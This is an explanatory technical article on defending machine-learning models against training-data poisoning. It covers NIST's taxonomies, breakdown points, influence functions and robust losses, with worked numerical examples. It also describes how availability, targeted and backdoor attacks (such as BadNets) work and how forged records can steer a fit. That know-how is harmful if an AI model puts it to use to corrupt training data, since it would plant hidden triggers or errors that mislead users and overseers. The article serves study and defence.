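# Robust statistics against data poisoning in machine learning: constraints and regularisation as defences

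## What data poisoning is and what NIST meant by robust statistics

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to change what the model does. An attacker can do this without touching the model, by adding false or misleading examples to the training set before the model is next trained. Defenders can look for the bad examples and delete them, which is called data sanitisation. They can also leave the data alone and train in a way that limits how much a minority of bad examples can change the model. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classified the second approach as "Robust Statistics", a term statisticians use for estimation methods whose results change little when a minority of the data is arbitrary.

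### How training data steer a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. A spam filter, for instance, turns the words of an email into a verdict, and its parameters fix how much each word counts. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. Write θ for the parameters, z₁ to zₙ for the training examples and ℓ for the loss. Training then minimises

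L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)].

*SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), explains that the average loss on the training examples is a stand-in for the expected loss on the inputs the model will meet in use. The model's builder cares about the expected loss but can't compute it, because the distribution of those inputs is unknown. Learning theory guarantees that the training average is a good substitute, with high probability and given enough examples, but only if the training examples come from the same distribution as the later inputs, a condition that anyone who supplies part of the training data can break.

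Suppose an attacker controls a share ε of the training set, the poison fraction. The average then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · (average loss on the clean examples) + ε · (average loss on the poisoned examples).

Training reduces the total loss over the clean and poisoned examples without distinguishing between them. It will therefore increase the loss on the clean examples whenever this reduces the loss on the poisoned ones by more. The size of that increase depends on how much a single poisoned example can influence the model.

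One of the simplest possible models predicts delivery times in minutes with a single number θ, using the squared loss (θ − y)² for a record y. The mean of the records minimises the average loss, so 99 genuine records with a mean of 30 minutes give θ = 30. Adding one forged record of 3,030 minutes doubles θ to 60. Under squared loss, each record pulls θ towards itself in proportion to its distance from θ. At θ = 60, the genuine records' total downward pull of 99 × 30 = 2,970 balances the forged record's upward pull of 3,030 − 60 = 2,970. A more distant forged record of 30,030 minutes would have pulled harder and raised θ to 330.

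Distortion is the change that poisoned points cause, whether in the parameters or in the error on fresh test data. Every defence against it assumes some limit on the attacker. Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker without limits could make the learner adopt any function, which is why researchers always bound the attack, most often by capping ε.

### What attackers want from poisoned data

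An attacker can add new examples to the training set or alter existing ones, and can falsify the inputs, the labels or both. In some settings the attacker cannot control the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest finished edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process determine whether it is labelled malicious. The taxonomy calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. The attacker's aim matters more to a defender, and the taxonomy uses it to separate three kinds of attack on the training data.

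An availability attack raises the model's error on most inputs until the model is useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example against spam filters, in which Nelson and colleagues wrote training spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate email. Crude availability attacks need a lot of poisoned data. Papernot and colleagues report an experiment by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Flipping labels at random degraded the classifier once about 40% of the training set was affected. When the attackers started with points that the model classified confidently, flipping about 30% did comparable damage.

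A targeted attack changes the output on a few chosen inputs and leaves other outputs unchanged. An attacker who controls labels can do this easily by inserting several mislabelled examples that resemble the target. Doing it with clean labels is harder, and most research concerns that case.

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues published the first demonstration, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the inputs when the model is in use.

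What a defence has to show depends on the attacker's aim. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, which engineers already monitor, so it is usually detectable, if late. A targeted attack may leave accuracy almost unchanged. For example, a model that misclassifies one extra input in ten thousand loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. A proof that poisoning cannot raise the average error by more than one percentage point therefore limits the damage from availability attacks, but gives little assurance that an attacker cannot get one particular email through. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

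Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers made several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. They sent millions of emails meant to shift the classifier so that other malicious emails would pass undetected. The filter kept learning from newly received mail, so the attackers could add to its training data by sending email. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. But they also cite work showing that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. The difficulty is therefore less reassuring for any model trained on data from the open web.

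### The 2019 draft and its one sentence

NIST first tried to organise this field in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), released as Draft NISTIR 8269 on 30 October 2019. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST and the four co-authors at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. To create a common vocabulary for later standards, they reviewed more than a dozen surveys and kept the themes and terms that recurred most.

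The taxonomy by Tabassi and colleagues has three dimensions: attacks, defences and consequences. It follows NIST's guide to risk assessment, which uses threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attack, under the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated them because the outcome also depends on the defence and may differ from what the attacker intended. In the delivery-time example, the forged record that doubles the mean would barely move the median, the middle value, so the same attack has a different consequence when the estimator changes. They did not try to quantify likelihoods or consequences, so the draft provides categories but no measure of how well any of them works.

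Under defences against attacks on training, Tabassi and colleagues list three entries.

- **Data encryption** keeps outsiders from reading the training data. An attacker who can read the data can build a substitute model and rehearse attacks on it.
- **Data sanitisation** tests how each example affects classification performance and removes those that cause high error rates. The draft's name for this procedure is "Reject on Negative Impact".
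- **Robust statistics** gets a single sentence. Such methods, in the draft's words, "use constraints and regularization techniques to reduce potential distortions of the learning model", and they do so without trying to detect the poisoned data.

Encryption addresses a different threat from the other two, since it does nothing about a contributor whose data the defender accepts willingly. That leaves sanitisation and robust statistics as the draft's only defences against poisoning. Neither can stop "logic corruption", the term Tabassi and colleagues use for tampering with the learning algorithm itself, which they count as poisoning. An attacker who can rewrite the training procedure can remove the robust part.

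Tabassi and colleagues name no method and cite no source in their sentence on robust statistics. A constraint, in the ordinary mathematical sense, is a hard limit on what the learner may accept or output, such as a maximum size for the parameters. Regularisation discourages some solutions without ruling them out. It adds a penalty to the training objective L(θ), so that training minimises L(θ) + λR(θ), where R is usually some measure of the size of the parameters and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Either can limit how far poisoned examples shift the model. Tabassi and colleagues do not explain how much distortion either one prevents, or against which attacks, but they warn that defences in general often require more computation and reduce accuracy.

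### Glossary entries that do not quite fit

The glossary of 104 terms at the end of the draft does not include "robust statistics" or "constraint". Three entries are close in meaning, but each has a different scope.

The glossary defines "regularization" as a training mechanism that helps a model generalise by reducing its sensitivity or complexity "with the intent of limiting exploitability". The entry does not mention poisoned data, and it covers both penalties against poisoning and penalties meant to protect a finished model from manipulated inputs. An example of the second kind in the glossary is the "Deep Contractive Network", which penalises variation in the output so that an attacker must change the input more. The term is therefore broader in the glossary than in the sentence on robust statistics.

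The closest entry is "robust learning", which describes learning algorithms that build on robust statistics and are "intrinsically less sensitive to outlying training samples". The entry is broader than the sentence in one respect, because it requires neither constraints nor regularisation, so replacing a mean with a median would qualify. The entry is also narrower, because it covers only outlying samples, and a poisoned example can lie close to the unpoisoned ones. A clean-label attacker may deliberately place it there.

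"Robust optimization" treats training as a game in which an imagined opponent changes the training points, within bounds, to make the training loss as large as possible, and the learner picks the parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. The poisoning formula above lets a share ε of the examples be anything and assumes the rest are sound, whereas here every example may be off, but only by a little. Training against small errors everywhere therefore does not by itself protect against one record of 3,030 minutes. Papernot and colleagues present a formula of the same form, from Huang and colleagues, as a defence against inputs manipulated at the time of use. The glossary entry refers to training points, however, and with suitable bounds the same mathematics can be used against poisoning too.

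Together, the entries point to a wider family of methods than the sentence does. These methods all bound the influence of bad data through the way the model is fitted. Some use constraints or penalties, and others use robust losses or estimators such as the median.

### Where "constraints and regularization" may have come from

Tabassi and colleagues name five surveys as primary sources. One is the 2018 version of a survey by Papernot and colleagues, and the 2016 version has a paragraph on defences against training attacks that closely matches the draft's sentence. It first describes how Rubinstein and colleagues used robust statistics to protect an anomaly detector based on principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They "constrain" the algorithm to search for directions that maximise a robust measure of spread instead of the standard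 deviation. The survey then describes how Biggio and colleagues made support vector machines less vulnerable to false labels by adding a regularisation term to the loss function. It thus discusses robust statistics, a constraint and a regularisation term within a few lines, all as defences against poisoning.

The glossary contains a second match, in its entry on regularisation, which refers to reducing "sensitivity or complexity". Papernot and colleagues write that Biggio's added term reduces the model's sensitivity to certain entries of a matrix, and that regularisation, as Barreno and colleagues had proposed it, removes complexity that an adversary could exploit. Tabassi and colleagues cite the 2018 version beside the glossary entry, which documents that link, but they cite nothing for the sentence on robust statistics. They also note that the surveys they used overlap considerably and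 often cite the same works, so the wording could have come from another source. The content matches closely, but no document shows that the sentence derives from that paragraph.

If the paragraph is the origin of the category, it explains why the category is vaguer than its wording. Vassilev and colleagues describe Rubinstein's method as maximising the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread based on medians, whereas ordinary principal component analysis maximises variance. They describe a change in what the algorithm optimises and mention no hard limit on the parameters, so the method is hardly a constraint in the strict sense. A strict reading of "constraints and regularization" would therefore exclude the method that may have given the category the word "constraints". It makes more sense to read the phrase broadly, as also covering changes to the objective.

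### What became of the category

NIST never finalised the draft by Tabassi and colleagues. It withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023 and keeps it available for historical purposes only. On the day of the withdrawal, NIST released a replacement for comment, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Oprea and Vassilev (2023). NIST's publication record for the withdrawn draft dates the final version of the replacement to 4 January 2024, and a new edition followed in March 2025.

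In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues keep the division between cleaning the data and changing the training, but their name for the latter is "robust training". They define it as modifying the training algorithm so that the resulting model is more robust. Constraints and regularisation have dropped out of the definition, and the examples are different in kind:

- ensembles, in which the defender trains several models and lets them vote on each prediction;
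- trimmed losses, which leave the worst-fitting examples out of the average;
- randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training to protect against flipped labels.

This describes the family better than the 2019 sentence did, because it states what the defender does and does not tie the category to two techniques. But Vassilev and colleagues use the heading only for availability attacks. Against targeted attacks they list access controls, sanitisation, records of where data came from, and differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the probability of any output. Against backdoors they describe, among other things, certified defences, which come with a proof of how much poisoning they withstand. Some of these split the training data into disjoint parts and train a model on each, so they are also ensembles, though listed under a different heading.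 The backdoor defences also include Rubinstein's robust principal component analysis, although its purpose was to protect anomaly detection in network traffic.

In 2019 Tabassi and colleagues listed ensembles and differential privacy as defences against attacks on a finished model, but NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists both as defences against poisoning. The techniques NIST once called robust statistics are now spread across several parts of the taxonomy, which has no single name for them.

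On 9 November 2026 NIST opened a further revision for comment, draft SP 2400-102, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), written with Vassilev, Oprea and two other co-authors. A NIST bulletin of the same day (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and how to mitigate them. SI is NIST's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence", and agentic systems carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 edition remains NIST's latest finished statement on defences against poisoning.

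### A point with weight zero

All these texts rest on a distinction between removing bad data and limiting their effect. It looks firm until one writes both in the same notation. Give each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let training minimise

w₁ · ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + wₙ · ℓ(θ; zₙ).

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Many robust methods lower the weights of examples that fit badly, and a trimmed loss gives the worst of them a weight of zero. An example with weight zero has no effect on θ, just as if it had been deleted. In the delivery data, a sanitiser that deletes the forged record and a trimmed fit that ignores it both give 30 minutes. The trimmed fit is hard to classify under the 2019 wording because it singles out suspicious points, which sounds like detection, but does so as a way of fitting the model.

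Sanitisation and robust training can both depend on a model's behaviour, so that does not distinguish them. "Reject on Negative Impact", a sanitisation method, judges an example by its effect on a model. Both approaches can also use voting among several models. Vassilev and colleagues describe a sanitisation method by Cretu and colleagues in which models trained on subsets of the data vote on what to remove, whereas in robust training the models vote on the predictions.

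The cases differ in when the weights become final. A sanitiser sets them before the final training run, so an example it removes cannot return. With a trimmed loss, the weights and the parameters are chosen together. Training typically alternates between fitting the model and reselecting which worst-fitting points to drop, so an example excluded in one round can return in a later one, once the model has changed.

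A sanitiser fails if it deletes honest records and keeps forged ones, but a trimmed fit can make the same mistakes and still work, provided that the forged records it keeps agree well enough with the honest ones to have little effect on the result. The drawback of trimming is that a fit set to ignore the worst ten records in a hundred will ignore ten even when only one is forged, or none.

By this criterion, trimming belongs with robust statistics, and Vassilev and colleagues also class it as robust training. A program that scores every record for strangeness once, sets the weights of the strangest 5% to zero and then trains as usual is doing sanitisation, even though it deletes no records.

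## How far a few bad points can move a model

Some forged records will get past any filter, and some will keep their full weight in any robust fit, so a defence has to limit how far those records can move the result. Comparing defences by this limit requires an exact definition of distortion and a rule about what the attacker may do.

### Ten readings and one forgery

The ten sensor readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have a mean and median of 5. A trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging. Dropping the lowest and highest readings here also gives 5. If an attacker replaces the 1 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 104.9, while the trimmed mean rises to 5.875 and the median to 5.5.

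Those numbers describe one attack, and a defender needs to know the worst one. Write X for the data, T(X) for the estimate and m for the number of points the attacker may change. The distortion is then

D(m) = the largest possible |T(X′) − T(X)|, over all datasets X′ that differ from X in at most m points.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026) call this quantity the m-sensitivity in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*. The ratio m/n is the poison fraction ε. For a model with many parameters, the length of the vector θ(X′) − θ(X) replaces the absolute value. One can instead measure the rise in test error. The two measures can disagree because parameters sometimes move a long way in a direction that hardly affects predictions.

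For the ten readings, the worst shifts are:

| Readings replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | 1.5 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 2.5 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 3.5 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate without limit. With ten readings, it is 1/10 for the mean, 2/10 for this trimmed mean and 5/10 for the median. With n readings, it is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median. Some authors instead define it as the largest fraction that can do only limited damage, so Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the mean a breakdown point of 0.

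An estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding 3 to every reading adds 3 to the estimate, cannot withstand corruption of half the readings or more. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) cites this as a well-known limit. An attacker who controls half the readings can make them a shifted copy of the genuine half, and no one can then tell from the data which half is genuine.

An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be heavily distorted. The median's worst shift grows from 0.5 to 3.5 before it breaks down, and 3.5 is a large error for readings that run from 1 to 9. Ke and Avella Medina therefore ask how many points an attacker must change to move an estimate by a given amount. The attacker must change two of the ten readings to move the median by 1, and four to move it by 3. Changing one reading is always enough to move the mean by any given amount. In their simulations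 with 1,000 observations, samples with more extreme values tended to allow larger shifts at the same poison fraction. The classical breakdown point cannot reflect this difference because it does not depend on the distribution of the data.

The breakdown point is even less useful for a learner with hard limits on its output, because no attack can move that output arbitrarily far. A program that outputs 5 whatever the readings never breaks down, though it is useless. Neither does one that computes the mean and restricts it to the range 0 to 10, even though a single forged reading can push its output to 10. For constrained models, only the size of the distortion is informative.

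Bad points can also flip a decision long before they make an estimate break down. Ke and Avella Medina tested whether the mean of a Gaussian distribution was zero, using samples from it, and bounded the fraction of points an attacker would have to change to overturn a finding that it was nonzero. That fraction was smallest when the true mean was close to zero. A classifier's prediction for an input near its decision boundary is fragile for the same reason, so a small distortion can be enough for a targeted attack.

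### What the attacker may do

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of contaminated data that researchers still use:

P_obs = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Each observation comes from P, the distribution of genuine data, with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from Q, which can be any distribution. The attacker picks Q without seeing the sample and can add bad points but not remove good ones.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger attacker. Under their strong contamination model, the attacker inspects all n genuine points, then replaces any of them, up to εn in total, with arbitrary points. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines one intermediate case, the oblivious model, in which the attacker must choose which points to corrupt, and how, before seeing any of them.

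The right model of a poisoner depends on how the data reach the learner. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted material on the web for data-collecting programs to find, or who send it directly to a spam filter or chatbot. Such attackers can add examples but cannot delete anyone else's, much as in Huber's model. The same is roughly true in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. A malicious participant fully controls one device's data but sees only a small part of the total.

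An attacker who takes over existing entries in a public dataset is better placed, because they can read the other entries before overwriting genuine ones. Only the strong model allows this. Huber's model and the strong model are easy to confuse. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, defines the poisoning problem by Huber's formula but then describes an attacker who picks a direction of attack after seeing the sample.

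A guarantee against the strong attacker also covers the weaker ones, so it is the safer choice when the defender does not know how the data might be corrupted. This extra caution may add little error. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), the best achievable error rates for the mean of a Gaussian differ by at most a logarithmic factor between adversarial contamination and Huber's model. However, rates leave out constant factors, and for the median the constant is nearly 2.

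Random noise differs from poisoning because nobody chooses it to do harm. Suppose faulty sensors spoil 10% of the readings but err upwards as often and as far as downwards. The mean becomes less precise but stays centred on the right value, and more data will restore the precision if the faults have finite variance. Poisoned readings can all err in the direction the attacker wants, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias if the poisoned fraction ε stays the same. A method that has coped well with random errors may therefore still be easy to poison.

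### The worst shift of the median

For Gaussian data one can work out exactly how far a Huber attacker can push the median. Let the genuine readings have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The attacker does most damage by putting all the forged readings on one side, say above the median. The new median μ + b must still have half of all the data below it, and everything below it is genuine. Genuine readings below μ + b make up a share (1 − ε)·Φ(b/σ) of the total, so

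(1 − ε)·Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, which gives b = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 10%, the worst shift is about 0.14σ. As ε approaches one half, the argument of Φ⁻¹ approaches 1 and the shift grows without limit, which agrees with the breakdown point.

The median shifts by the same amount however far above it the forged readings lie. In the example, replacing the 1 with a 6 moves the median to 5.5, as does replacing it with 1,000. An attacker can therefore do the maximum damage with ordinary-looking values that an outlier filter would miss.

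An attacker who can also delete genuine readings can move the median further. Removing a share ε of the readings from the bottom and adding the same share at the top shifts the median by b, where Φ(b/σ) = 1/2 + ε. When ε is 10%, the shift is 0.25σ, compared with 0.14σ for an attacker who can only add readings.

No estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median in Huber's model. If two Gaussians have means 2b apart, which is 0.28σ at ε = 10%, an attacker can add forged readings to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Any estimate from such data must be wrong by at least b for one of the two. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that an error proportional to ε is unavoidable even with infinite data, and Loh shows that the median attains the exact minimum worst-case error among estimators that shift by the same amount as the data.

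The limit also depends on what the defender can assume about the genuine data. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the defender can assume only that the variance is at most σ², the unavoidable error is of order σ√ε, because an attacker can hide a shift in rare, extreme values. At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1, ten times ε.

### From one number to a fitted model

Few models have a formula for the worst shift as simple as the median's, but almost any smooth model has an influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes as one begins to put weight on a single point. For the mean, the influence of a reading x is x − μ, which has no limit. For the median, it is +1/(2f) if x is above the median and −1/(2f) if x is below, where f is the density of the data at the median. For a Gaussian, the size of this influence is about 1.25σ, however extreme x is. When ε is small, the worst shift is roughly ε times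 the largest influence.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool to modern machine learning. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the training objective L, and add a small weight ε on a point z, so that the objective becomes L(θ) + ε·ℓ(θ; z). At θ̂ the slope of L is zero, so the slope of the new objective there is ε·∇ℓ(θ̂; z), where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase in the loss on z. The parameters must move until the total slope is zero again. A move of Δ changes the slope of L by about HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, or its curvature. Setting HΔ + ε·∇ℓ(θ̂; z) to zero gives

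Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z).

The gradient measures the pull of the new point, and Koh and Liang describe the curvature as the "resistance" of the others. Replacing one point with another moves a weight of 1/n from the old point to the new one. In the sensor example, with the squared loss (θ − y)², the curvature is 2. At θ = 5 the gradient is 8 for the reading of 1 and −1,990 for the forged 1,000. The formula gives a shift of (1/10) · (1,990 + 8)/2 = 99.9, which is exactly how far the mean moved. The formula is exact here because squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so replacing a point does not change H. For other losses the result is an approximation.

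The curvature of the loss varies by direction, and a point has more influence in directions where the other data constrain the model only a little. In a spam filter with one weight per word, thousands of emails determine the weight of a common word. If a word appears in no genuine email, no genuine data constrain its weight, so a few forged emails can set it almost freely. A backdoor attack exploits the same weakness by using a pattern that clean data do not contain.

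Koh and Liang also derive the effect on the loss at a single test input, which equals the parameter shift multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that input. A targeted attacker can therefore look for training points that move the model in a direction that changes the loss at the target input. Koh and Liang used the formula to build such attacks.

### Three places to put a limit

Suppose the poisoned points have total weight ε, no gradient among them is longer than G, and the curvature is at least c in every direction. To the same approximation, the distortion is then at most

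ε · G / c.

Data sanitisation tries to reduce ε. Robust statistics leaves ε alone and works on the rest of the expression.

One way to limit a bad point's influence is to bound its gradient. Under squared loss the gradient grows with a reading's distance from the estimate, so G has no limit. Under the absolute loss |θ − y| the gradient is always +1 or −1, and the estimate that minimises the loss is the median. The average absolute loss has curvature 2f at the median, so the general formula reproduces the median's influence of ±1/(2f). Bounded-gradient losses and gradient clipping use this idea, and trimming goes further by giving some points no influence. But in a linear model the gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the input, so bounding the slope does not bound G if an attacker can submit arbitrarily large inputs.

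Another defence is to raise the curvature. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective adds λ to the curvature in every direction, including those in which the data add none. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, c is then at least λ. However, the penalty also moves the estimate when there is no attack. In the sensor example, adding a penalty of θ² to the average squared loss doubles the curvature from 2 to 4 and halves the shift from 99.9 to 49.95, but it also halves the estimate without an attack, from 5 to 2.5. The shift still has no upper limit, because the penalty does not limit G.

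The remaining option is to restrict which points or parameters the learner accepts. If readings must lie between 0 and 10, an attacker who replaces one of the ten can move the mean by at most 0.9, by turning the 1 into a 10. Restricting only the estimate to that range is a much weaker defence here, because the forged 1,000 still moves it from 5 to 10. Both restrictions depend on choosing the right range, and a genuine reading of 12 would fall outside this one.

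The 2019 NIST draft's wording covers penalties and restrictions, but it has to be read broadly to cover bounding the gradient, which is what distinguishes the median from the mean.

### When the approximation fails

The influence function is a slope at ε = 0, so it becomes less reliable as ε grows. For the median of a Gaussian one can compare it with the exact answer:

| Poison fraction ε | Exact worst shift | ε × largest influence |
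|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.013σ |
| 10% | 0.140σ | 0.125σ |
| 25% | 0.431σ | 0.313σ |
| 40% | 0.967σ | 0.501σ |
| 50% | no limit | 0.627σ |

According to a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues, reproduced in Loh's lectures, the straight line is quite accurate for simple estimators of this kind up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5% and 25%, and at 25% the line underestimates the worst shift by 27%. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), however, point out in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* that the worst shift of many robust regression methods grows like √ε near zero. No fixed multiple of ε bounds such a curve, however small ε is.

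Coordinated points cause a different problem, because the formula adds up the points' separate effects, but similar points reinforce one another. Removing one member of a cluster may change the model very little, while removing the whole cluster changes it a great deal. To test how much this matters, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models, which are convex, on five datasets. From each dataset they removed 1,700 groups of training points, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and compared the predicted change with the change after retraining. They chose most of the groups so that the points in them were similar or acted together.

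The predictions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually understated the size of the effect. For the mean, this happens because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the group being removed. If that group makes up a quarter of the data, removing it leaves only three quarters of the curvature, so the true shift is a third larger than the prediction.

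This matters for poisoning because the distortion from a batch of forged points is the change that removing them would cause. A defender could use influence estimates to judge which of several data sources would do the most damage if it were corrupt, but could not use them to guarantee an upper limit on that damage. Even the ranking might be wrong under attack. Koh, Ang and colleagues constructed counterexamples to the general pattern, and they did not test groups made by an attacker trying to defeat the estimate.

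Neural networks do not satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Their training objectives are not convex and have many local minima. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a small change in the data can send training to a different minimum, which calculations around the old minimum cannot predict. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the assumption that the slope is zero fails too.

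Koh and Liang reported in 2017 that influence-function estimates remained informative for a small image-recognition network. They checked this by removing a training point and continuing to train from the existing parameters, which makes a jump to another minimum less likely. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies the assumption that retraining starts from the final parameters as one of two large contributors to the error of influence functions, along with incomplete training. That assumption does not hold for a defender who retrains from scratch on cleaned data. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the quantity being estimated is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

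Computing the influence function more accurately removes only some of this error. *MAGIC* (2025) computes a neural network's influence function exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run instead of relying on the curvature at the end. The result is still a slope at ε = 0, so it can give the exact effect of a vanishingly small weight on one forged example but a badly wrong estimate of the combined effect of a thousand coordinated examples.

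## Losses and trimming that limit the weight of a single point

The median minimises the absolute loss, whose slope is equally steep for every record, so an outlier has no more influence on the estimate than any other record. M-estimation generalises this idea by having the defender choose a loss whose slope stays small for records that fit badly, and then train as usual.

For a model that predicts a label y from inputs x, the loss depends on the residual r = y − x·θ, the gap between the label and the prediction. Charles University's *Robust regression*, a teaching page, gives the general form. With a loss ρ, the fit minimises ρ(r₁) + … + ρ(rₙ). Writing ψ for the derivative of ρ, the minimum satisfies

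ψ(r₁)·x₁ + … + ψ(rₙ)·xₙ = 0.

Each term is the pull of one record on the parameters, and at the minimum the pulls cancel out.

### Four losses

Four common losses are listed below. The squared loss carries a factor of ½ here so that its derivative is simply r.

- Squared loss: ρ(r) = r²/2 and ψ(r) = r.
- Absolute loss: ρ(r) = |r|, and ψ(r) is +1 or −1.
- Huber's loss: ρ(r) = r²/2 up to a threshold γ and γ|r| − γ²/2 beyond it. So ψ(r) = r up to the threshold and stays at +γ or −γ beyond it.
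- Tukey's bisquare loss: ψ(r) = r·(1 − (r/k)²)² up to a cut-off k and 0 beyond it. The loss itself levels off at k²/6.

Statisticians call Tukey's loss redescending because the pull of a record rises, then falls back to zero as the residual grows.

Software usually measures residuals in units of their typical spread. R Documentation's *Robust Fitting of Linear Models* gives defaults of γ = 1.345 for Huber's loss and k = 4.685 for Tukey's. For a residual of 3, the squared loss is 4.5 with a pull of 3, and the absolute loss is 3 with a pull of 1. Huber's loss is 1.345 × 3 − 0.90 = 3.13, and its pull stops growing at 1.345. Tukey's loss is 2.91, and because 1 − (3/4.685)² is 0.59, its pull is 3 × 0.59² = 1.04. The table compares this residual with a smaller and a larger one.

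| Loss | Pull at r = 1 | Pull at r = 3 | Pull at r = 10 | Weight at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Huber | 1 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 0.13 |
| Tukey | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is ψ(r)/r, the weight that would give the record the same pull under squared loss. Software can fit all these models by computing the weights, running a weighted least-squares fit and repeating both steps until the results stop changing. Because the weights change with the fit, this method is robust statistics and not sanitisation.

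*Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of the 1964 paper) describes such estimators as "intermediaries between sample mean and sample median". When an attacker replaces the 1 in the ten sensor readings with 1,000, Huber's loss with a threshold of 4 gives an estimate of 5.89, between the median of 5.5 and the mean of 104.9. The estimate would still be 5.89 if the forged reading were a million.

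The threshold of 4 is 1.345 times the spread of the data, which R estimates as about 3 from the median absolute deviation. The attacker must not be able to inflate this threshold. The standard deviation of the poisoned readings is about 300, so a threshold based on it would be about 400, and the estimate would rise to about 50.

Robust losses are less precise than least squares on clean data. According to R-Forge's *psi functions*, k = 4.685 gives Tukey's loss 95% efficiency, so with Gaussian errors it needs about 5% more data for the same precision. The median, which minimises the absolute loss, needs about 57% more, and this is the main reason to prefer Huber's or Tukey's loss to the absolute loss.

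### A false label and a far-out input

In regression, a record's pull on the fit is ψ(r)·x, where ψ is the derivative of the loss, r is the residual and x is the input. Huber's loss bounds ψ(r) but not x. An attacker who can submit a false label but not an unusual input therefore gains little. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall a classical result that a single record with both a corrupted label and a corrupted input can move Huber or absolute-loss regression without limit.

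Suppose ten genuine records have inputs 1 to 10 and labels equal to their inputs, and the model is a line through the origin. The correct slope is 1. The table gives the fitted slope after an attacker adds forged records, written as (input, label).

| Forged records | Squared | Absolute | Huber, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at (5, −1,000) | −11.3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| One at (50, 0) | 0.13 | 1 | 0.82 |
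| One at (60, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| One at (60, −6,000) | −90.2 | −100 | −100 |
| Six at (10, 0) | 0.39 | 0 | 0.09 |

Under the absolute loss, each record's weight in determining the slope equals its input. The genuine records have a combined weight of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, so a forged record with an input of 50 cannot move the line. A forged record with an input of 60 outweighs them, and the line passes exactly through it, so the attacker can choose any slope by choosing the label.

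With one forged record at (60, 0), both robust losses do worse than the squared loss. They fit a line close to the forged record, so the genuine records have the large residuals and their pull is capped. Under squared loss, the genuine records pull harder as the line moves away from them, which holds the slope at 0.10. The last row shows the same effect with six forged records at (10, 0), whose inputs are within the genuine range. They make up only 37.5% of the data, but together they also pull with a force of 60.

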